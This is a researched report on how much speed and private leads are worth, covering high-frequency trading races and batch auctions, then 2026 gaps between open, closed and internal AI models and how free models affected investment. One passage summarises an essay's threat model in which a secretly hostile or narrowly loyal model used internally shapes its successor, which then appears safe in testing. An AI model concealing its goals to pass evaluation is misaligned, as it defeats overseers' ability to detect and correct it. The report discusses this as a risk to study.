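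## Stock exchanges, public prices and the race for speed

Most GPS users soon stop benefiting from extra accuracy, but on a stock exchange an advantage of a few millionths of a second can be worth paying for year after year. Exchanges publish their prices, so the public baseline is high. *High-frequency traders*, firms whose computers send and cancel orders in tiny fractions of a second, gain an advantage over that baseline by paying to see prices slightly sooner and act on them slightly faster. They rent space next to the exchange's computers, buy direct data feeds and send signals between cities by microwave.

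### One trade

Suppose futures on the S&P 500 share index trade in Chicago, and a fund that tracks the index trades near New York. A market maker, which makes money by posting prices at which it will buy and sell, offers shares in the fund at $500.01. The futures price then jumps, and each share in the fund is now worth $500.06. The market maker's offer is out of date, or *stale*. The firm whose buy order arrives first gets the shares for 5 cents less than they are worth, unless the market maker cancels the offer before then.

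Economists call this kind of trade *latency arbitrage*. It needs no secret information. The exchange handles messages one at a time in the order they arrive, so somebody comes first even if every firm sees the news at the same moment and reacts equally fast. If eight such firms are watching and one of them, the market maker, posted the stale offer, the other seven try to take it before the market maker can cancel it, and the market maker loses that race seven times out of eight.

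The winner makes 5 cents a share whether it was ahead by a second or by a microsecond (a millionth of a second), and the runner-up makes nothing. Because the size of the lead hardly matters, contest sensitivity, in the terms of the race models, is extremely high.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, followed the futures and the fund from 2005 to 2011. The median duration of an opportunity fell from 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to 7 over that period, while the median profit per opportunity stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded. They estimated that the opportunities in this one pair of securities were worth roughly $75 million a year.

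Traders became more than ten times faster, but this did not eliminate the profit from trading first, because that profit depends on how often and how far prices jump. Competition only raised the speed a firm needed to win it. A shared baseline therefore does not necessarily slow a race when the reward goes to whoever moves first.

### What the losers' messages show

Ordinary market data record completed trades and successful cancellations, so they omit firms' failed attempts to trade or cancel. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2021) obtained data that include the failed attempts, covering about 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days on the London Stock Exchange in 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same stock at the same price, at least one succeeded and at least one failed, and the second message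 came too soon to be a reaction to the first.

The average stock in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner beat the first loser by 79 microseconds on average, and most often by only 5 to 10. In about 4 percent of races, the loser's message had reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order. Races took up a total of 0.043 seconds of each stock's trading day and accounted for about 22 percent of its trading volume.

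An average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that about £60 million a year was at stake in the United Kingdom. If six equally fast firms split that sum, each would get £10 million. A firm that became reliably 10 microseconds faster than the rest could win nearly all of it, so the improvement would be worth up to £50 million a year. If the other five then made the same improvement, each firm would be back at £10 million, minus what it had spent. The real gain from a small improvement is lower, because of the random delays and because different firms may be faster at picking up different signals.

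Six is a realistic number of competitors, since the six most successful firms won 82 percent of the London races and also accounted for most of the losses. Few firms could afford to compete over prices, even though the prices were public.

#### Who pays for the race

Market makers recover their losses by charging everyone more. Suppose that for every 80 trades with ordinary investors, a market maker has 20 trades with people who privately know that the price is about to move by 10 cents, and loses 5 races after public news that moves it by the same amount. If it charges *h* cents on each trade, it breaks even when

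80*h* = (20 + 5)(10 − *h*),

which gives *h* of about 2.4 cents. Without the races, the 5 disappears and *h* falls to 2 cents, a saving of 16 percent.

Aquilina and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the London data and find that ending latency arbitrage would cut the cost of trading by 17 percent. Profits from races came to £41,900 for every £1 billion traded. Extending this rate to stock markets worldwide gives about $5 billion a year, with a range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how one defines a race. The worldwide figure is rough because it assumes that other countries' markets work like London's, and it leaves out similar races in futures, bonds and currencies. The researchers think the cost is too small for ordinary households to worry about but meaningful for large investors.

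### Removing the reward for a tiny lead

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges hold *frequent batch auctions*. The exchange would collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price, so arriving first within the period would bring no advantage.

In the example, the market maker would usually have time to withdraw its stale offer before the auction. If it didn't, the firms trying to buy at $500.01 would have to compete on price instead of speed. Their bids would push the price toward $500.06, so the market maker would lose little.

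A faster firm would still gain if the news came so late in the period that its order made the current auction and its rival's did not. The chance of that is the firm's lead divided by the length of the period:

| Lead over the rival | Chance that the lead matters, continuous trading | Chance that it matters, auctions every 100 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| **10 microseconds** | Nearly 100% | 0.01% |
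| **1 millisecond** | 100% | 1% |
| **100 milliseconds** | 100% | 100% |

Auctions therefore remove the value of a tiny lead but not of a large one. Traders could still use computers, and prices would stay public.

### Where exchanges have tried auctions and delays

Taiwan is the best test of auctions, although it moved away from them. Its stock exchange matched orders every five seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) studies the exchange's 100 largest stocks. After the switch, market makers lost 8.4 hundredths of a percent of a trade's value to prices moving against them just after the trade, up from 4.7. The rest of what they charged, which covers their equipment, the cost of holding shares and their profit, fell from 17.7 to 15.1. Overall, trading became slightly more expensive, by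 5.1 percent relative to similar Korean stocks, though the two effects canceled out in the less heavily traded stocks.

The switch came just as the pandemic hit world markets. Indriawan and colleagues chose Korea for comparison because its response to the pandemic resembled Taiwan's, and they left February, March and April out of their main analysis. The result still comes from a single exchange, and the interval between Taiwan's auctions was fifty times as long as the one Budish and colleagues suggest.

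Citadel Securities, a large high-frequency trader with a stake in the answer, sees the switch differently. Its *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) compared Taiwan with Hong Kong and found that continuous trading brought higher volume, narrower gaps between buying and selling prices, more stable prices and better *price discovery*, meaning that prices reflected new information better. The disagreement may come partly from the choice of comparison market and partly from measurement. An auction has no continuously posted buying and selling prices, so researchers have to infer them from the orders left over after each round.

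The argument about price discovery has some merit, because a firm that takes a stale offer in New York brings the fund's price into line with the futures in Chicago. But when Indriawan and colleagues checked how well Taiwanese prices reflected information, some measures improved after the switch, some got worse and others did not change.

The case for speed is stronger when trading is slow to begin with. Between 2010 and 2014, Taiwan shortened the time between its auctions from 25 seconds to 5, and *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) found that this improved the market overall. Aquilina and colleagues also credit the move from human to electronic trading with making markets cheaper to use. Neither finding implies that investors gain much when a price adjusts 10 microseconds sooner.

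#### Speed bumps

Some exchanges have instead added a short delay, or *speed bump*. IEX, an American exchange, holds up incoming orders by 350 microseconds. This gives IEX time to see price changes elsewhere and update some of the orders waiting on its books before a fast trader can reach them. The delay does not change which trader arrives first, because it applies to all of them.

When IEX became a full exchange in 2016, it moved stocks over in alphabetical order, so researchers could compare those that had moved with those that had not. Hu's *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (2018) found that trading costs fell on average. According to Markets Media's *SEC’s Hu Says IEX Helps Market Quality*, Hu also found that IEX contributed no more to price discovery as an exchange than it had as a private trading venue. The SEC, the American regulator, requires exchanges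 to give immediate access to their prices, but its staff treat a delay of less than a millisecond as too small to count. A millisecond is more than twelve times the average winning margin in London.

In 2015, the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a less even-handed speed bump. It added a random delay of 1 to 3 milliseconds to orders that would otherwise trade immediately, but exempted certain orders from firms that post prices. Those firms could watch trades on other exchanges and withdraw their offers while incoming orders were still delayed. Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of a Millisecond*, found that this raised the fast firms' profits at the expense of other firms posting prices and of the market as a whole. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) calls the evidence on speed bumps mixed, and cites another study of the same exchange that found no direct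 effect on the gap between buying and selling prices. Rules meant to reduce the value of speed can evidently create a new private advantage if they exempt some competitors.

#### Why exchanges keep the race going

Jagannathan, a finance professor, observes that frequent batch auctions have not caught on despite their advantages, and calls for experiments to find out why and what the research might be missing. One possible reason is that exchanges earn more when trading volume is higher. In Taiwan, volume rose after the switch to continuous trading, probably because the races themselves produce trades. By 2021 only one American exchange operator, Cboe, had permission to run batch auctions for shares. It planned to hold them on one of its smaller exchanges, alongside continuous trading.

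An exchange that switched entirely to auctions would lose revenue, while investors would get the savings. A company that supplies a public AI advisor might likewise profit from selling faster or earlier access to it, even if its customers as a group would be better off not competing for that access.

### Being first and being far ahead

Some prizes in AI, like the stale offer, may require only a short lead. If an AI model finds a flaw in widely used software, an attacker may need to be only an hour ahead of the people who would repair it. Other prizes require a long lead. A company that designs a better computer chip gains little if rivals can produce an equally good design a week later, because it needs months to manufacture and sell the chip. If a public advisor cut a private lead from a year to a week, the chip design would lose most of its value, but the software flaw might lose none.

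A public advisor would therefore reduce competition for prizes that require a long lead much more than competition for prizes that go to the first mover. The trading studies cannot show which kind of prize matters more in AI, because they measure a prize that a fixed rule creates hundreds of times a day. A trading firm that loses one race can try again a minute later, but a race to build a dominant AI might happen only once.

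As with GPS but unlike with AI, neither the public baseline nor a private lead helps anyone build better technology, except that a trading firm can spend the money it earns by winning races on equipment.

The danger is different too. Trading firms share some risk from market crashes, and Jagannathan found that holding auctions a minute apart would make crashes significantly less severe. But markets can recover from a crash, so these firms have never had to weigh the advantage of a faster computer against the risk of a disaster that would permanently end the contest for everyone. An exchange can also change the rules for all its traders at once, but nobody has that power over all AI developers, so governments would have to agree on and enforce a cap on private capability.

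## How far public AI models trail private ones

Leads in AI last weeks or months, compared with microseconds for the fastest traders on a stock exchange. There are two gaps to measure. Open-weight models trail the best closed models, which people can use through a hosted service but cannot download. The closed models on sale trail the ones their developers have not released.

Only the second gap is strictly a private margin, because anyone who pays can use the best released model. The first gap measures how far the public baseline would fall if the hosts raised their prices or cut people off, as happened with one of the strongest American models in June 2026.

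### Open-weight models behind closed ones

From January 1 to May 28, 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch compares models using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). For each day in that period, it found the open-weight model with the highest score, then the most recent day on which the best model in the world had not been significantly better. The lag is the time between those two days.

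The result depends heavily on how "significantly" is defined. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of the resamples, even if it lost in all the others. If the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rises to six months.

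The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0), from August 2025, but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), from November 2025. On best estimates, it was at least five months behind when it was released. But its score could plausibly have been anywhere from 148.4 to 159.3, so it may also count as matching later models under the looser test.

The gap in scores averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025. The lag seems to have grown slightly, but the two gaps in points are hard to compare because the scale has shifted. Epoch likened the earlier 7 points to the difference between o3 and GPT-5, which are less than 3 points apart in the 2026 data.

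#### Public and private tests

A simple way to measure how far open models trail closed ones is to count the time between a closed model first reaching a given benchmark score and an open model reaching it. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several such thresholds on September 12, 2024, and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 passed them on January 20, 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. Private tests are a useful check because developers can tune a model to a public test or accidentally train it on the questions.

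By this method, open models in May 2026 were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. Both gaps had been growing since the release of DeepSeek-R1.

The gap measured on private tests may be somewhat too large. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, whose software may make the models perform worse. Some of the private tests were also partly exposed to closed developers. But every developer trains on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain, and the large closed labs have more feedback from real customers, so the gap in everyday work could be wider than the gap on private tests.

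In October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis changed its Intelligence Index. On the old version, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a version in which tests with private questions or answers carry 60 percent of the weight. Opus 5.5 still scored 58, but Kimi fell to 46.

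The switch to private tests is probably only part of the reason. The new index also added scientific research tasks, on which Kimi scored 34 percent and the best closed model 63 percent. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents that was in both versions, Kimi beat every closed model.

#### The gap in December 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a more favorable estimate for open models, using another Artificial Analysis scale, designed to compare models over time. Raschka measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high as the open model to the day the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. Measured to December 3, when Kimi was still the best open-weight model, the lag was 93 days.

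A lag measured on release day therefore looks shorter than an average over every day, such as Epoch's. Other release-day lags were 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on December 1. An American institution unwilling to run a Chinese model would have had a baseline about three months older than that of an institution willing to use Kimi.

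The gap also varies by subject. In July 2026, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes assessed Kimi K3's hacking ability. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for top American models.

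Moonshot had largely closed this gap by the next version, then deliberately reopened part of it. Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* how the company measured the new model's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before releasing the weights. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, compared with 33 percent for Kimi K3. An open-weight developer can therefore also have a more capable model in private than the one it releases.

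Closed labs may widen their lead where they can learn from their users. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests they might train models directly on user feedback, which developers of downloadable models mostly don't see. The owner of a hosted public advisor with a billion users could then use their feedback to build a stronger private model.

### Released models behind internal ones

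Outsiders usually cannot test internal models, so the gap between those models and public ones is hard to measure. METR estimated it at about two months on average in 2026.

Individual cases give only rough limits on the gap. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that METR received GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, four weeks before its release, so OpenAI had the model for at least that long before the public did. Guidance from 2025 recommends at least 20 business days for many safety evaluations, so a developer that follows it will usually be about a month ahead of the public even if it releases a model as soon as testing ends.

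Longer figures often include time before the model was ready to use. GPT-4 finished its initial training about seven months before its release in March 2023, but a model at that stage still needs a lot of further training to be a useful assistant. For a race, the more relevant date is when the developer's own staff begin using the model for their work.

The two gaps add together. If Anthropic had been using Fable 5.1 internally for two months before releasing it, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been about four months behind what Anthropic's staff had when its weights came out, and about five months behind by December 3.

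### The restricted releases of 2026

Claude Mythos was an exception to the two-month average. Anthropic began using a first version internally on February 24, 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations so they could secure their software, in a program called Project Glasswing, but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. On June 9, 15 weeks after internal use began, it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The Glasswing partners had waited less than half as long as the public.

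Users then had Fable 5 only briefly. According to the same essay, the US government placed export controls on it and kept OpenAI's GPT-5.6 from public release. *Model access for third-parties*, written in late June, reported that the public could not get the most powerful internal models at any price. It attributed the government's growing role to worries about security and competitiveness, as well as favoritism toward the labs.

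The restrictions did not stop later releases. Fable 5.1 was publicly available by the start of September, and by late October Artificial Analysis had tested it alongside OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But the episode showed that a government can quickly lower a public baseline set by hosted models. It also complicates Raschka's figures, because he measures Amazon Ergo's lag from Fable 5's launch on June 9, although the public temporarily lost access to that model soon afterward.

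Public models rarely become available everywhere at once. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between 2018 and May 2026, and notes that the companies sometimes released models later in Europe or did not release them there at all. As a result, the public baseline in Paris may at times have been a version behind the one in New York.

### One model with two levels of access

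On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

Because Anthropic hosts the model, it can apply different filters to different accounts. Fable 5's safeguards, for example, passed some requests to a weaker model. Suppose a hospital's security team and an anonymous user both ask how an attacker could exploit a flaw in a patient-records system. Anthropic could let the model answer the hospital, whose identity it has checked, and block the answer for the anonymous user. If both asked for help with a tax return, they would get equally good advice.

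A single number of months cannot describe the gap that tiered access creates, because the gap depends on the task. An anonymous user gets the same help as a hospital with a tax return, but may never get the help the hospital gets with an exploit, however old the model is. A public advisor can therefore be at the frontier on most subjects while a selected group keeps an advantage in the few that matter most for attack and defense. Tiered access depends on hosting, because someone who downloads a model can remove its filters.

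### What else separates insiders from the public

*Model access for third-parties* ranks five reasons a lab's employees can have better access to models than outsiders, from most to least severe: the lab never releases a model, releases it late, adds safeguards, makes it too expensive or limits how much people can use it, or does not let outsiders train it for their own tasks.

The author expected safeguards to matter little, but several researchers who replied disagreed. One said that cybersecurity safeguards had recently been a huge issue for research on controlling AI systems. Another, who worked on long-term strategy, found that Fable blocked ordinary requests fairly often. A METR researcher said that always having to work under Fable's safeguards would seriously impair METR's ability to measure how well models do AI research.

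OpenAI and Anthropic run programs that relax the cybersecurity safeguards for approved organizations, but one commenter knew of no equivalent for the safeguards on AI research. These complaints come from a small group who use models in unusual ways, so they are weak evidence about the typical user's experience. They matter more for a race, because AI research is where a more capable private model can help build the next one.

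Differences in spending can produce a larger capability gap than the one between open and closed models. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort, for $0.98 per task, and 58 at maximum effort, for $10.04. That 23-point gap is almost twice the 12-point gap between Opus 5.5 and the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Two people using the same model can therefore get very different advice if only one can afford the higher effort setting. Cheaper alternatives narrow the difference. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, scored 55 for $1.27 per task.

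A lab can also ration use when its computers are busy, and may give its employees priority. *Model access for third-parties* expresses optimism that charities could pay for safety researchers' access if labs sold their best internal models without a markup, but this would not help the general public much.

Employees can probably also *fine-tune* a model, meaning train it further on examples of the task they need done. The author doubts that being unable to fine-tune would hold outsiders back much in using a model. A commenter replied that fine-tuning and access to a model's internal workings matter much more for people who study how models behave.

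### The dispute over delaying release

Most safety testing is done ahead of a model's public release, but *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that the danger may begin earlier, when the developer uses the model internally to build a stronger one. The first model's goals help determine the second's, so if the first is secretly hostile, or loyal only to a few people, its successor may be too. By the time anyone tests the successor for release, it may be capable enough to appear safe, and the developer will have strong competitive reasons to believe the result.

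If a company delays only the release, this process continues while fewer people can see it. Outside researchers have weaker models to study and work with, and the public and politicians know less about what is coming. According to the essay, Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. The essay also proposes that companies release models that are nearly able to automate AI research before using them for their own research, reversing the usual order.

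Delaying only the public's access to new models would also increase the margin by which private capability exceeds the public baseline. It would lengthen the period of hidden progress, which undermines joint restraint in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

Laws that impose duties when a model is released can unintentionally encourage companies to keep models private. The essay's example is California's SB 53, which requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a report on catastrophic risks before publicly releasing a frontier model. A company could avoid or postpone that duty by keeping the model internal. The author suspects that such rules may do more harm than good, but is far from confident.

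The main argument for delaying public release is the risk of misuse. Software companies often publish a security fix before every user has received it, and an attacker can study the fix to discover the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the open-weight GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each, before the fixes had reached users. If defenders get a stronger model some months before everyone else, they can find and repair flaws while attackers still have weaker tools. Project Glasswing was an attempt to give defenders this head start.

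According to the essay, delaying public releases probably reduces misuse in the short term. It describes the effect over one to five years as less certain, because gradual releases teach people what models can do and let many more defenders use them, while a long delay followed by a sudden release could leave society unprepared. The essay also discusses permanently keeping the public version well behind to give defenders as large an advantage as possible, but says this would be expensive and require a lot of discipline.

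Delaying the release of a closed model protects people only until open-weight models catch up. If that takes three to ten months, defenders have about that long to prepare, whatever the closed lab decides. Hacking ability improved greatly between Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in only a few months. The essay's author thinks defense is probably harder against biological weapons than in cybersecurity. But refusing dangerous biology questions hinders defenders less than refusing dangerous cybersecurity questions, which favors tiered access over withholding the whole model.

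### Whether companies would release a model that can do AI research

In interviews in August and September 2025, 17 of 25 researchers from leading labs and universities expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. *Model access for third-parties* likewise says labs will probably reach superintelligence before they widely release a superhuman AI researcher. Until then, it expects public models to trail internal ones by three to six months, a lag that would matter more if progress accelerated.

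The same author gave about a 10 percent chance that Mythos-level models would be the last generation on general sale. One reader objected that labs could hardly keep their revenue growing without selling better models. The author replied that labs might find more customers for existing models, show stronger ones privately to investors, or get money from the government. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra to the public, so commercial pressure to release evidently remains strong.

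The incentive to release a model may weaken if the model becomes worth more to its owner than customers would pay for it. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had each found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first and withheld their methods from the public. The announcement shows that labs can already learn things of great military and commercial value from models that nobody else can use. It does not measure the gap between public and private models, because a released model might have found the same weaknesses.

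## Whether strong free models have slowed frontier investment

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model about as good at mathematics and science as OpenAI's o1. Other strong open-weight models have followed, so the period since then is a rough natural experiment on how strong free models affect investment, though it has no comparison group.

The three predictions about a public baseline imply different things for the industry:

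| | Damping | Shift to private capability | More intense racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spending** | Grows more slowly than it would have | Keeps growing, mostly on models better than the free ones | Speeds up after a strong free release |
| **Prices** | Even the newest models lose their premium | Old capability gets cheap, but the newest models keep their premium | The newest models keep a premium, but only briefly |
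| **Entry** | Labs that only match the free models leave | Few labs can afford to compete | New labs start from the free models |
| **Secrecy** | Labs have less reason to hold models back | Labs give away weaker models and keep the best closed | Labs guard their methods but release models quickly |

### Spending and computing power

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spend the most on AI data centers. Their combined capital spending, meaning what they spend on buildings and equipment, has grown quickly:

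| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capital spending** | $251 billion | $416 billion | $720–740 billion |
| **Growth over the previous year** | | 66% | 73–78% |

The first two totals come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* and include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Fitzgerald (2026) reports the plans for 2026 in *Follow the CAPEX* and expects the four companies to spend about a trillion dollars in 2027.

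Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* uses company filings, including Oracle's, and finds that capital spending has grown about 70 percent a year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Epoch fitted one trend to the whole period, so it did not test whether growth changed when R1 was released in January 2025, but the yearly totals show no large slowdown afterward.

Growth in computing power slowed before R1 was released, so R1 could not have been the cause. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

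These totals include computers used to serve customers and to develop new models, but only the second use measures investment in the frontier. OpenAI discloses enough to separate the two roughly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024 and about 1.7 million a year later. About half of its computing in 2025 went to research and training. Half of 1.7 million is more than twice OpenAI's entire total at the end of 2024, so its research computing almost certainly grew a lot in the year after R1.

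Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

### Prices of old and new capability

The price of a fixed level of capability has fallen rapidly. Using data up to early 2025, Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year.

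The price of a class of models falls much more slowly than the price of reaching a fixed score, because each new model in the class is usually better than the last. Du (2026) estimates in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that the price of economy models halves every 1.10 years (a fall of about 47 percent a year) and that of mid-tier models every 1.55 years (about 36 percent a year).

At the top, prices have hardly fallen. Companies charge by the *token*, a fragment of a word. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, lists what leading models cost when R1 came out and when Moonshot released Kimi K3, another strong open-weight model, in July 2026. The prices for a million tokens of output include:

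| | January 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Most expensive closed model listed** | $60 (o1-preview) | $50 (Claude Fable 5) |
| **New open-weight model, from its developer** | $2.19 (DeepSeek R1) | $15 (Kimi K3) |

The closed model cost 27 times as much as the open one in 2025 and about 3 times as much in 2026. Nearly all of the change came from the open model's higher price. Cheaper open models were still available, such as Zhipu's GLM-5.2 at $4.40, but the newest capability stayed expensive even in models with public weights. This pattern fits the shift to private capability better than a damping of investment.

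Customers also kept paying for closed models. Taboga cites a study of usage from May to September 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can easily switch between models. Closed models handled about 80 percent of the tokens at an average of $1.86 per million, compared with $0.23 for open models, so they received about 97 percent of the money.

By July 2026, the closed models of four leading American labs processed 23 percent of OpenRouter's tokens. If they still cost eight times as much per token as the other models, they received about 70 percent of spending. The market had grown so much that these labs' closed models processed nearly forty times as many tokens as in January 2025.

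*AI Capex 2026* (Patience, 2026) noted in February that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was growing fast but was only a fraction of what the cloud companies were spending on infrastructure for them. Much of the spending therefore depends on expected future revenue, and free models would reduce that spending only if they made investors and managers less optimistic about that revenue.

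### What investors expected after R1

Investors became less optimistic for a few days in January 2025. On January 27, Nvidia lost 17 percent of its market value, close to $600 billion, which NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* called the largest one-day loss in American history.

They were reacting mainly to R1's reported cost. DeepSeek put the computing cost of training the underlying model at $5.6 million, and a later account put R1's additional training at about $0.3 million. A common estimate for GPT-4 was $79 million. DeepSeek's figure left out earlier research and experiments, and later analyses questioned it. But if training had become that cheap, AI companies might need far fewer chips. This argument differs from damping, in which companies spend less because a free model has reduced what they can gain.

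*Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025), a preliminary paper, comes closer to measuring the prize. After adjusting for general market movements, Zhao found that shares of American AI providers and their hardware suppliers fell 4.6 percent in the days after R1's release. Among other companies, those that had talked most about generative AI gained 1.2 percent relative to the rest, worth about $200 billion in total. Investors apparently expected some of the profit from AI to move from the companies that supply it to the companies that use it, and a public baseline would shrink the prize in this way.

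The suppliers did not cut back. At the time of the selloff, an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *AI stock rout* doubted that the leading cloud companies would pause their plans, and the year's results supported that view. By October, Amazon expected capital spending of roughly $125 billion for 2025, CIO Dive reported, and it now plans $220 billion for 2026. Meta (2026) reported $72 billion for 2025 and plans about twice that for 2026. Nvidia's revenue was $82 billion in the three months to April 2026, up from $44 billion a year earlier.

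### A better test from Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is more informative about competition than R1, because Moonshot did not claim to have made AI much cheaper. The release mainly told investors that there was one more supplier near the frontier. Share prices moved as follows:

| | Around R1's selloff (January 24–27, 2025) | Around Kimi K3's release (July 15–17, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Nvidia** | −17.0% | −4.6% |
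| **Alphabet** | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| **Meta** | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| **Alibaba** | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| **MiniMax** | – | −17.1% |
| **Zhipu** | – | −35.1% |

Zhipu had the strongest open-weight model until Kimi K3 overtook it, and MiniMax sold a similar product. Alibaba also develops open-weight models, but it can earn money from them through its cloud and other businesses. Taboga concludes that a new open model hurts labs most when they sell something similar and have little else to sell.

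The evidence is suggestive at best. Taboga does not treat the price changes as effects of the release, because at the time companies were reporting earnings, investors were already revaluing chip stocks, and the war between the United States and Iran had intensified again.

A lower share price does not mean that a lab does less research. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, soon had a stronger open-weight model, GLM-5.3, which in October led the open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

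The largest American companies hardly changed their plans either. In July the four biggest spenders planned to invest a combined $720 billion to $745 billion in 2026, and in October they planned to invest $720 billion to $740 billion. Microsoft lowered its figure by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering computing capacity.

### Entry, retreat and changes in release policy

The spread of free models has coincided with more organizations entering the market. According to research cited in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025), the number of open-weight models and the number of organizations making them have both grown faster than their closed equivalents since 2023. Many of these models are variants of other organizations' models, so most of their makers are not serious competitors at the frontier.

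Björkegren found that across 47 releases, long-term American bond yields typically rose by about a tenth of a percentage point around open releases and fell by about as much around closed ones. One possible reason is that companies borrow to build their own systems around open models, which would be another kind of investment. But the sample is small, and in some tests the rise after open releases was hard to distinguish from the general trend.

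Retreats are harder to count, because a lab that stops training frontier models may never announce it. SpaceX is a partial example. Its AI lab, formerly xAI, had the least computing power of the five leading American labs at the end of 2025, and SpaceX has since begun renting some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. It may have lost hope of winning, or it may simply earn more from renting out the chips than from using them. The lab was still competing in July 2026, when its Grok 4.5 was on sale.

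Changes in release policy are easier to see than effects on investment. Meta had offered its Llama models for download since 2023, but in April 2026 it released the stronger Muse Spark only as a hosted service. Meta has told investors that it expects its Muse products to become highly profitable as they get cheaper to run. Making that profit would be harder if competitors could host the same model.

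OpenAI moved partly toward open release. On August 5, 2025, it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that scores 140.8 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Two days later it released the closed GPT-5, which scores 150.0. The free model was about as capable as o3-mini, which OpenAI had started selling in January. Google likewise publishes the weights of its small Gemma models and keeps Gemini closed.

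These choices match the prediction that labs give away weaker models and keep their best ones private. But a company may also keep a model closed because hosting it earns money. In September 2025, Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only as a hosted service, although it scored no higher than an open-weight model the company had released in July.

### Why rising spending does not refute damping

Spending data alone can't show whether free models slowed investment, because nobody knows how much companies would have spent without them. The four largest spent $416 billion in 2025. If they would otherwise have doubled their spending to $502 billion, free models reduced investment by $86 billion. If their spending would otherwise have grown by only 40 percent, to $351 billion, free models increased it by $65 billion.

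Demand grew at the same time, partly because AI got cheaper. Total use on OpenRouter rose about a hundredfold between January 2025 and July 2026. Free models can therefore reduce the profit on each answer but increase the number of answers so much that companies still need more data centers. This spending serves customers and doesn't necessarily reflect a race for better models.

Spending also responds slowly. At the end of September 2026, Google had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, so some of its spending in later years will reflect decisions it has already made.

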